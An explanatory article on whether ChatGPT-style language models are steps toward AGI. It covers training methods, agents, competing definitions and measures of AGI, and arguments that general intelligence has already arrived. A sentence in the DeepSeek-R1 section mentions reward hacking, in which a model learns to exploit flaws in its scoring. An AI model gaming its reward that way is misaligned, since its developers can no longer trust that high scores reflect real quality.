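# Whether ChatGPT-style systems are a step toward artificial general intelligence, and how commentators describe the AI race

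## What are ChatGPT-style systems, and what would a step toward AGI be?

ChatGPT is a computer program that answers written requests in conversation. OpenAI, an American AI company, released it in November 2022, and rivals soon offered similar products, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network whose basic training is predicting the next piece of a text. Researchers, executives and journalists have argued ever since about how these systems relate to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI with roughly human breadth of ability. Some regard them as progress toward AGI and others as a separate technology with little bearing on it. A third group thinks AGI is already here. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for example, ended a press briefing in September 2026 by welcoming reporters to the "AGI era", as Franzen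 reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026). Over the same years it became common to describe AI development as a race between companies and between the United States and China.

Much of the argument is confused because "ChatGPT" and "a step toward AGI" can each mean several things. This section starts with how engineers build such a system.

### Predicting the next token

A neural network works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words, punctuation marks or fragments of words, and represents each token as a number. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. The splits can look odd because they depend on how often strings of letters occur together.

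In a 2022 demonstration, OpenAI used a short prompt asking a model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. The tokenizer turns this prompt into roughly fifteen numbers. The network replaces each number with a vector, a long list of values that can encode the token's possible meanings. A mechanism called attention then mixes information between the vectors, layer after layer, so that each reflects its context. For example, the word "moon" helps distinguish this "landing" from the top of a staircase. The network then produces a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A short answer takes perhaps a hundred rounds.

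Those probabilities come from training. The network processes a stretch of real text and at each position receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. An optimization procedure then slightly changes the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to reduce the penalty. People don't have to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the token that comes next. Older networks had to process a document one word at a time. The Transformer, a 2017 design that underlies all modern LLMs, processes the whole document at once, which made it practical to train on enormous amounts of text from the internet.

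Scaling means improving models by adding computing power, data and parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. According to Keller and Eisenmann, the surprise was that large models trained on this single objective could handle a vast range of tasks, whereas researchers had previously trained a separate network for each task, such as translation or classifying reviews.

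### Turning prediction into an assistant

Predicting how a text continues is a different task from doing what someone asks. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a retrained version of GPT-3, and used the moon prompt to show the difference. In OpenAI's example, GPT-3 responded with four more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the Big Bang and evolution. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios for *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern as though the prompt were text on a random webpage. Its prediction was reasonable, since such a request on a webpage may well be part of a list of similar ones. InstructGPT replied that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth for everyone to see.

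Reinforcement learning from human feedback produced this change. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked several outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their rankings. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a training algorithm made high-scoring answers more probable. A contractor comparing the two moon outputs would presumably rank the sentence about pictures above the list of further requests, and training on thousands of such judgments makes the model more likely to answer a request.

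Contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times bigger. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the rate of invented material fell from 41% to 21%. Yet the training on human feedback used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training, and OpenAI suggested that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. If so, an assistant gets its manner from human feedback but most of its knowledge from next-token prediction.

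OpenAI trained ChatGPT by the same method as InstructGPT, a closely related model, using conversations in which contractors had written both sides. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers. One reason it gave was that reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". A reward model reflects what raters like, and the raters liked longer answers that looked thorough.

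### Training on problems with checkable answers

Mathematics and programming do have a source of truth. A program can compare a final number with the known solution, or run a piece of code against tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) used such checks to train a reasoning model and published the method in *DeepSeek-R1*. It started from an ordinary pretrained model, skipped the stage of imitating human answers, and rewarded only a correct final result and a format that kept the working separate from the answer. It did not specify how the model should reach the answer.

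For each question the model generates sixteen attempts. Each attempt *i* earns a reward *r*, and the algorithm works out how far that reward stands above or below the group:

advantage of attempt *i* = (*r* of attempt *i* − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the sixteen attempts are right. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the token sequences of the right attempts more probable. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is nearly 4, so a rare success counts for more. If all sixteen fail, their rewards don't differ, so the model learns nothing from them. The procedure can therefore start only from problems that the model already solves occasionally, and it is debatable how much of the result is new ability rather than existing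 ability made reliable.

Either way, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, surpassing the average human competitor. The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, though nobody had asked for longer ones. They began to include checks and second attempts, and at one point the use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. When DeepSeek doubled the permitted length late in training, accuracy jumped again. Developers could therefore scale the amount of working a model does before it answers, as well as the model's size.

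This method doesn't work for the moon prompt, because no program can check whether an explanation suits a six-year-old. The first version of DeepSeek's model was also poor at writing and mixed English with Chinese in its reasoning. For the finished product, DeepSeek returned to reward models based on preferences. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the scoring. A reasoning model given the moon prompt may therefore start by working through what a small child knows about rockets, for example, but it learned what makes a good final answer more from preferences than from answers a program could check.

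### From chatbot to agent

The ChatGPT of November 2022 took in text, returned text, and did nothing between messages. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) traces the product from there to ChatGPT Work, which carries out long jobs across apps and files, and then to Dots, which OpenAI introduced in September 2026. A Dot is an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. It has its own computer and browser in the cloud, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working after the user has closed the chat. The moon prompt could now start a job in which a Dot finds photographs, lays out a picture book, waits for approval, and sends the book to a printer.

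An agent's model still predicts tokens. The software around the model, called the harness, turns it into an agent. The harness supplies instructions, descriptions of the available tools and a record of the work so far. When the model produces text in an agreed form that requests a tool, such as a web search or a mouse click, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record and runs the model again. TechSpot notes in a report on Anthropic's prices that agents therefore often send a model the same material repeatedly. Anthropic estimates that this material can make up half or more of the tokens in some long tasks.

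Memory works in much the same way. A model can take in only a limited amount at once, known as its context window, although these windows have become large. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, accepts up to a million tokens of text and images, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. On longer jobs, systems usually compressed the record into a summary, which could leave out why an earlier fix had failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces the model that powers Dots, describes a different method for coding work, in which the model keeps notes from one window to the next and can search older windows. This is closer to keeping searchable records than to the lasting learning that some critics say these systems lack.

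Images also enter as tokens. Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5 finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* using only raw screenshots, whereas earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with a harness that gave them extra tools. The newest addition is teams of agents, in which one agent can split a job among others, each with its own context window. OpenAI's guide for developers, *GPT-6.2*, lists "Multi-agent" among its core concepts, and Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* that users would soon be able to control several Dots.

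A system's performance can depend heavily on its harness. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar interactive environments. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% on it, but Nvidia reached 100% with the same model by adding elaborate memory and tools, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. The model behind a product name can also vary. OpenAI mentions in a footnote to the Astra announcement that the GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's chat mode differed slightly from the one in its work and coding modes. A statement about what "ChatGPT" can or cannot do therefore means little without a date, a model and a harness, and many statements still in circulation describe the program as it was in 2022.

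### Three meanings of "a step toward AGI"

People who call these systems a step toward AGI may mean that the systems are closer to AGI on some measure. They may mean that AGI will eventually use some or all of the systems' design. Or they may mean that the systems bring AGI nearer indirectly, by attracting money and talent and by helping with research. Each claim needs different evidence. The people below are hypothetical, but none of their positions is strange.

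OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. A researcher could accept that AI has moved closer to human ability on this measure. She could also believe, without contradiction, that AGI will need a network that keeps learning throughout its working life, built on principles nobody has yet found, and that engineers will then discard the present design. Similarly, airships carried paying passengers across the Atlantic before aeroplanes did, but modern airliners owe almost nothing to them.

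A reader could also expect a language model to be one part of a future AGI without counting any current test score as progress toward it. Fletcher and Khan (2026) make points in *Pathways to AGI* that support this position. They caution that high benchmark scores may reflect heavy optimization around known tasks, and they treat parity with humans in coding or translation as evidence of specialized competence. They also think it more useful to ask which combination of models, tools, institutions and incentives could produce general intelligence than to ask which model is smartest. The record since 2022 gives this view some support. Developers have added reasoning, tools and memory to a next-token predictor and have so far kept the predictor, though they could still replace it.

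A third person rejects both claims. He thinks the scores are misleading and the design is a dead end, yet he expects AGI sooner because of these systems. His reasons might be commercial. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, and a market of that size pays for chips, data centers and salaries that a different approach could later use. His reasons might also be scientific. For more than a decade, the best proven bound on small gaps between primes was 246, meaning that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most that much. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the bound to 240, and GPT-6 Astra then helped lower it to 186. A tool that can help with number theory in this way might also help someone find a better AI design, possibly one that replaces it.

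The indirect effect could also be negative. If chat products absorb most of the money and able researchers, a more promising approach may get neither, and someone who thinks the present design is a dead end could reasonably conclude that its success has delayed AGI. These two sceptics disagree about where the money and researchers would otherwise have gone, which test scores do not measure.

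## What counts as artificial general intelligence?

Describing AGI as "roughly human breadth of ability" leaves open which abilities count, how well a machine has to perform and which humans it has to match. The researchers who coined the term did not settle these points, and later definitions settle some of them in different ways. A system can therefore meet one definition while falling well short of another.

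### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security that almost nobody in AI noticed. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) traces its reinvention to 2001, when several researchers decided to write a book about the field's original goal, a machine with the full range of human intelligence. By then people were calling chess programs and spam filters "artificial intelligence", so the book needed a different name. The group rejected "Real AI", and nobody was happy with "Synthetic Intelligence". Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree and would later co-found DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" on a mailing list, and the group settled on it in 2002. Around 2005 Gubrud pointed out in an online discussion that he had used the term first. Todd's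 *Do we already have AGI?* gives a later date, about 2007, which is roughly when the book came out, and credits Ben Goertzel, who co-edited it.

The term originally expressed an ambition. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Goertzel told Musser that in the field's lean years people considered anyone who talked about building thinking machines "a nutcase". A research goal can stay vague for a long time without much harm, but the vagueness became a problem once companies and journalists wanted to know whether a particular product had reached the goal.

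### Generality and level of ability

The range of tasks a system can do is separate from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate, as Musser puts it. Someone who cares only about generality can therefore say that AGI arrived years ago, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, does. By contrast, many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, which is mainly about how well a system performs.

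In 2007 Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined the two dimensions by defining intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Both dimensions are continuous, so this definition sets no point at which AGI begins. Most later definitions put that point at the human level. Goertzel calls that level arbitrary, but Todd gives a practical reason for choosing it. AI with narrower abilities than people remains a tool that makes them more productive, whereas AI that could do nearly everything people do would be more like additional workers, and could also do the research that leads to better AI.

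Generality is hard to measure even when everyone agrees on the tasks. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that an average score is not enough, because two systems with the same average can behave very differently. Their remedy looks at how a system's successes spread over easy and hard tasks:

generality = 1 ÷ spread, where spread² = ∫ (*h* − *h̄*)² *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

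Here *ψ*(*h*) is the system's success rate on tasks of difficulty *h*, and *h̄* is the average difficulty of its successes. Suppose tasks are equally common at every difficulty from 0 to 20. One system solves everything up to difficulty 10 and nothing harder. Another solves a random half of the tasks at every difficulty. Both solve half the tasks overall, but the reliable system's spread is about 9 and the erratic one's is about 18, so the reliable system counts as twice as general. This fits the intuition that users can depend on it within its limits. However, a system that solved every task up to 20 would have a spread of about 26 and count as the least general of all. The formula therefore makes sense only for comparing systems of similar overall ability.

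### Work, percentiles and learning

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, dates this wording to 2018 and notes that it does not require consciousness, emotions or human-like thinking. Todd reads it to mean that an employer would have to prefer the AI to a person for almost any job.

The word "most" could refer to occupations, hours worked or wages paid. A system that did every desk job better than people but could not repair a roof might meet the definition by one measure but not another. The standard also changes as the economy does. If AI makes some kind of work very cheap, that work loses much of its economic value, and people shift to work that AI does badly. A system could then fall short of the definition partly because it had already changed the economy.

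Google DeepMind's definition, set out in *Levels of AGI* (2023) by Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and colleagues, requires a system to perform a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as judging its own confidence or learning new skills. It grades the system's performance on these tasks against that of people. "Emerging" AGI is at least as good as an unskilled person. "Competent" AGI reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" the 90th and "virtuoso" the 99th, and "superhuman" AGI outperforms everyone. According to Todd, the paper's 2025 update still rated the systems of the day as emerging.

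Because the comparison is with skilled adults, a machine has to translate as well as a middling translator, for example, which is much harder than matching a random adult who speaks one language. Todd defends this choice by arguing that employers don't hire people at random either. But "a wide range" has the same weakness as OpenAI's "most", since two careful evaluators could list different tasks and reach different conclusions.

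François Chollet, the researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, objects to defining AGI by performance. In a 2019 paper he argued that high scores show skill, which developers can produce with enough training data. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation that runs his tests, instead defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can learn, as efficiently as a human does. If one program learns a new card game in twenty games and another needs ten million to play it equally well, OpenAI's definition would treat them alike, but by Chollet's definition only the first shows much intelligence.

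ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by counting the actions a system takes in an unfamiliar environment and comparing that number with the median for people who finished the same level. The count excludes everything the model learned in training. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet first. People also bring decades of experience to the test, though they have read far less text, and there is no agreed way to compare that experience with a model's training.

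Other writers prefer milestones that do not depend on breadth. Holden Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The forecasting group AI Futures uses "Automated Coder" for a system that could replace an AI project's entire programming staff. A specialized system might reach either milestone while remaining poor at ordinary tasks. These milestones may be more useful than any definition of AGI to someone worried about the consequences of AI.

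### A score based on ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaces "a wide range" with a list of abilities. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by giving people many mental tests and analyzing which scores go together. The theory places general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Each of ten broad abilities counts for 10% of the AGI score, and a score of 100% means AGI. The table shows the results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, with an example of the kind of task behind each result.

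| Ability, worth 10% each | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether a sandwich takes longer to make than bread | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Find the constant that gives an integral a certain value | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits the available flights | 0% | 7% |
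| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognize a shape after rotation | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms match | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
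| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues consider memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck, because a system that cannot keep what it learns has to start again in every interaction. Developers partly compensate by putting more material into the context window. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as a workaround that becomes expensive and unreliable when a task runs for days or weeks. They suggest adding a component that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it gains experience.

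The tasks, however, test behavior. One is to recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation. An agent that keeps searchable notes, as GPT-6 Astra does for coding work, might answer correctly without any change to its parameters. It would seem to earn the marks under the task as written, but the paper's discussion describes such lookups as a substitute for memory. Evaluators would have to decide whether to give credit, and their decision could change the total score by several points.

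Nobody appears to have published a score for a model newer than GPT-5. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the figures describe AI in 2025. Todd expected the later GPT-5.4 to score higher when run in an agent harness, especially on memory, but doubted it would reach 100%.

Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge that the score leaves out physical skills, that its examples are in English, and that other weights would be reasonable. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to 44%. A full score requires high proficiency in all ten areas, which is more than a college degree implies, so many educated adults would presumably fall short. The score does not predict economic effects, which Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately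 treat as separate. They point out that the iPhone earned billions without being generally intelligent.

### What an average hides

A system that scores 100% on nine abilities and zero on long-term memory storage has an average of (9 × 100 + 0) ÷ 10 = 90%, the same as a system that scores 90% on all ten. But the system without memory might produce a brilliant analysis on Monday and need someone to explain the project to it again on Tuesday. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this case and recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

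The geometric mean separates the two systems. It multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so the evenly able system still gets 90%, but a single zero makes the product zero and the other system gets 0%. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats both means as members of one family:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) ÷ *n*)^(1/*p*)

Each *s* is the score on one ability, and *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and for very negative *p* it approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results for *p* between −1 and 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

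These figures are fragile because the geometric mean is very sensitive to scores at or near zero. GPT-5's should be zero, but Fourati reports 16% because the calculation replaces any zero with a floor of one millionth to avoid breaking down. With a floor of one trillionth, the same scores would give about 4%. Similarly, if the imaginary system's memory score rose from 0% to 1%, its average would barely move, but its geometric mean would jump from 0% to 63%.

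Which mean is better depends on whether strengths can compensate for a missing ability, and that varies with the job. Answering a single question in mathematics needs little long-term memory, but managing a building project for six months needs a lot. Some people who lose the ability to form new memories after a brain injury need constant help but may still reason and converse well. Nobody would put their intelligence at zero, as the geometric mean would if they scored zero on memory.

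### Do model scores share one general factor?

Psychologists use "general intelligence" in a more technical sense. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a common factor, *g*, explains the pattern. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looks for a similar factor in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. He uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. In human test scores, that combination typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation between people.

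Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had results on the same five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. A single component accounted for 90% of the variation in these results. Some of that is because newer models tend to be better at everything. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share was 77%. An earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found about 66% across 591 models, so the existence of a general factor is fairly well supported.

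The evidence for the "fall" in the title is weaker. The factor accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. Krakauer plausibly attributes the drop to companies pursuing different designs and specializing in areas such as code. But the statistical tests show only that each group has one general factor and no detectable second one. They don't establish that the drop is real, and with seven models in each group, one or two unusual models could account for it.

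Krakauer also reports that once the general factor is removed, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks are negative, and concludes that models trade off some abilities against others. The method itself may produce much of this pattern. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so after its removal each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero. That alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, close to Krakauer's −0.24. The individual correlations could still be informative, since competition mathematics and advanced science stay positively correlated with each other, as do arithmetic and programming.

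Even a very strong general factor would not show that any model is an AGI. The method analyzes differences between models, so it cannot detect a weakness that all of them share. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both score zero on memory storage. If every other model did too, scores on that test would not vary and could not affect the factor. Spearman's *g* helps predict a person's performance on one test from their performance on another, but the definitions above concern what a system can do.

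### One system under each definition

GPT-6 Astra is a suitable test case because its release in September 2026 prompted Brockman's remark about the "AGI era". There is no generally accepted test for AGI, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes, and the available results are more relevant to some definitions than to others. The most relevant figure for OpenAI's own definition would be a score on GDPval, the company's test of realistic tasks from paid occupations, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI published none for Astra. OpenAI did report 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles office workflows, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of complex professional tasks. Those percentages do not show whether Astra outperforms people unless people have attempted the same tasks under similar conditions.

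| Definition | Requirement | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality alone (Agüera y Arcas) | An open-ended range of tasks, at any level | Works across mathematics, coding, computer use and professional tasks | Yes, as did much earlier models |
| OpenAI | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | No GDPval result; 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam | Not shown |
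| Google DeepMind, "competent" level | Matches the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks | No published rating; earlier systems rated "emerging" in 2025 | Open |
| Chollet | Learns any human skill as efficiently as a human | 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, 99.9% with one suited to OpenAI's models; ARC Prize does not claim that it is AGI | Not shown beyond the test's environments |
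| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% across ten abilities | No published score; GPT-5 had 57% in 2025 | Unknown |

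## Are today's systems already generally intelligent?

GPT-6 Astra clearly meets only the most lenient definition above, which requires generality but no particular level of ability. Some researchers argue that the stricter definitions require too much and that language models are already generally intelligent. They first argued this about GPT-4, more than three years before Astra.

### The case for GPT-4

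In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on an early version of GPT-4. They defined AGI as systems whose broad abilities, "including reasoning, planning, and the ability to learn from experience", are at or above the human level. Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023) quotes them as calling GPT-4 "a significant step towards AGI". Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance* quotes their stronger claim that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI itself.

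The team made up its own tests because GPT-4 might have seen any existing benchmark during training, Bubeck explained in Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023). GPT-4 had even learned a code that Google had hidden in one collection of tests to detect this. Bubeck asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in mathematical papers, because he was fairly sure that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online. GPT-4 wrote a program that drew an imperfect but recognizable one. The researchers later deleted the code for the horn and asked for a unicorn again, and GPT-4 put the horn back, according to a New York Times report that also ran as Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*. Bubeck concluded that GPT-4 had grasped the concept of a unicorn. In another test, the team asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a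 nail, and it suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows and resting the laptop on top of them.

These are anecdotes, and the Microsoft researchers admitted in the paper's introduction that their approach was subjective and informal. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called the paper an example of companies using the research paper format for publicity. Outsiders could not check the results because Microsoft had used a more powerful version of GPT-4 than the public one.

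GPT-4 also fell short of the paper's own definition, which includes planning. Bubeck's favorite illustration was to ask it to change one digit in a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588 to get a specified result. Getting 591, for example, requires finding that the first 7 should become an 8. GPT-4 picked a digit without trying alternatives, then produced a justification for its wrong answer. Reasoning models do try alternatives before they answer, so this particular failure was a limitation of 2023 models. Bubeck also thought that proving theorems people don't know how to prove would be an unambiguous test. He wondered aloud what would follow if GPT-5 proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A proof found with AI arrived in November 2026.

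Later in 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that general intelligence had already arrived, without calling GPT-4 an incomplete version of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* relies mainly on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from the prompt. Earlier systems did only the tasks that engineers had planned for, such as playing chess in the case of Deep Blue. A language model can attempt any task that someone can describe. One example is a request for "equiantonyms", which the essay defines as opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take". Few people have ever used the word, so a model has to work from the definition. The essay compares such models to the ENIAC of 1945, which was slow and unreliable by later standards but was already a general-purpose computer.

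Their case for generality is stronger than their case for human-level ability. They say that the models perform competently at nearly any information task people can do in words, as long as someone can measure the result. That was doubtful in 2023, when by their own account the models made simple arithmetic mistakes and invented court cases. Their comparison with the ENIAC is misleading because a slow general-purpose computer still gets the right answer eventually, whereas a model that adds badly may never get it.

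### The argument from behavior

In February 2026 *Nature* published a Comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on both philosophy and data science. They answer yes, and their argument has roughly this form:

1. Individual people have general intelligence.
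2. We recognize it in them from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. We should apply the same standard to machines.
4. Current language models supply as much evidence of this kind as we ask of people, or more.
5. Therefore current language models have general intelligence.

The first premise is about individuals, and no single person can solve every problem or master every field, so Chen and colleagues think it unfair to expect this of a machine. They add that a generally intelligent system doesn't have to work like a human brain or surpass people. Chen told Erika Johnson, who described the Comment for the University of California, that critics often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence.

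For the fourth premise, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest, which they call Turing-test level, consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They say that current models have reached the lower two tiers, and they don't require the third because hardly any person reaches it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis nine months later may count toward the superhuman tier, depending on how much of the work the AI did.

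Some philosophers doubt that the question has a single answer. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, describes human-level intelligence as "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. If so, a separate score for each ability, like those Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, is more informative than a verdict. Chen and colleagues could accept this and still argue that people and models both have enough of these abilities to count as generally intelligent. They concede that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but they think some cases are clear, such as people above it and pocket calculators below it.

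### What the Turing test measured

Some of the evidence for the lowest tier comes from an experiment at the University of California San Diego. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that an interrogator should exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. If interrogators can't reliably do so, the machine passes. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, followed this design closely. (Benjamin Bergen, the co-author, is not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the Comment.)

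Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, who took turns as interrogator and as human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. Some models received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, plus background such as recent news. Others were also told to act as a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators were paying attention. They later repeated the test with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI system as the human.

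| AI system | Five-minute games | Fifteen-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

Random guessing would give 50%, so interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human more often than they picked the actual human. This held for both the undergraduates (69%) and the online participants (76%). People who knew a lot about language models or frequently used chatbots were not reliably better at spotting them.

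It is much less clear that the test measured intelligence. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it was given a persona, although its parameters, and presumably its intelligence, stayed the same. GPT-4o, which could write working computer code, did no better than a program from the 1960s. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen point out that a model can't win through simple tricks alone, since it has to seem more human than the real person it is compared with. Even so, they suggest that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making mistakes as a person would.

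Chen and colleagues' case would be only slightly weaker without this result. It depends mainly on the expert tier, because using slang can't explain a gold medal in mathematics.

### Can behavior be enough?

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objects to any purely behavioral standard for intelligence. In the discussion under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, he imagines an enormous look-up table that lists every possible conversation up to some length, with a sensible reply beside each one. A computer that only looked up replies in this table could converse as well as a person. Maudlin thinks nobody would call the computer intelligent, though the people who filled in the table would be.

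Nobody could build such a table, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of only 20 tokens, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant because his point is about the concept of intelligence. If an unintelligent system could in principle produce the right behavior, intelligence must be something more than the behavior.

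This seems correct, and if so, the informal definition Chen and colleagues start with is too broad, because the table would count as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had argued that if passing a test isn't sufficient for intelligence, people should improve the test rather than add rules about how to build the system. But a large enough table would pass any improved test scored only on answers.

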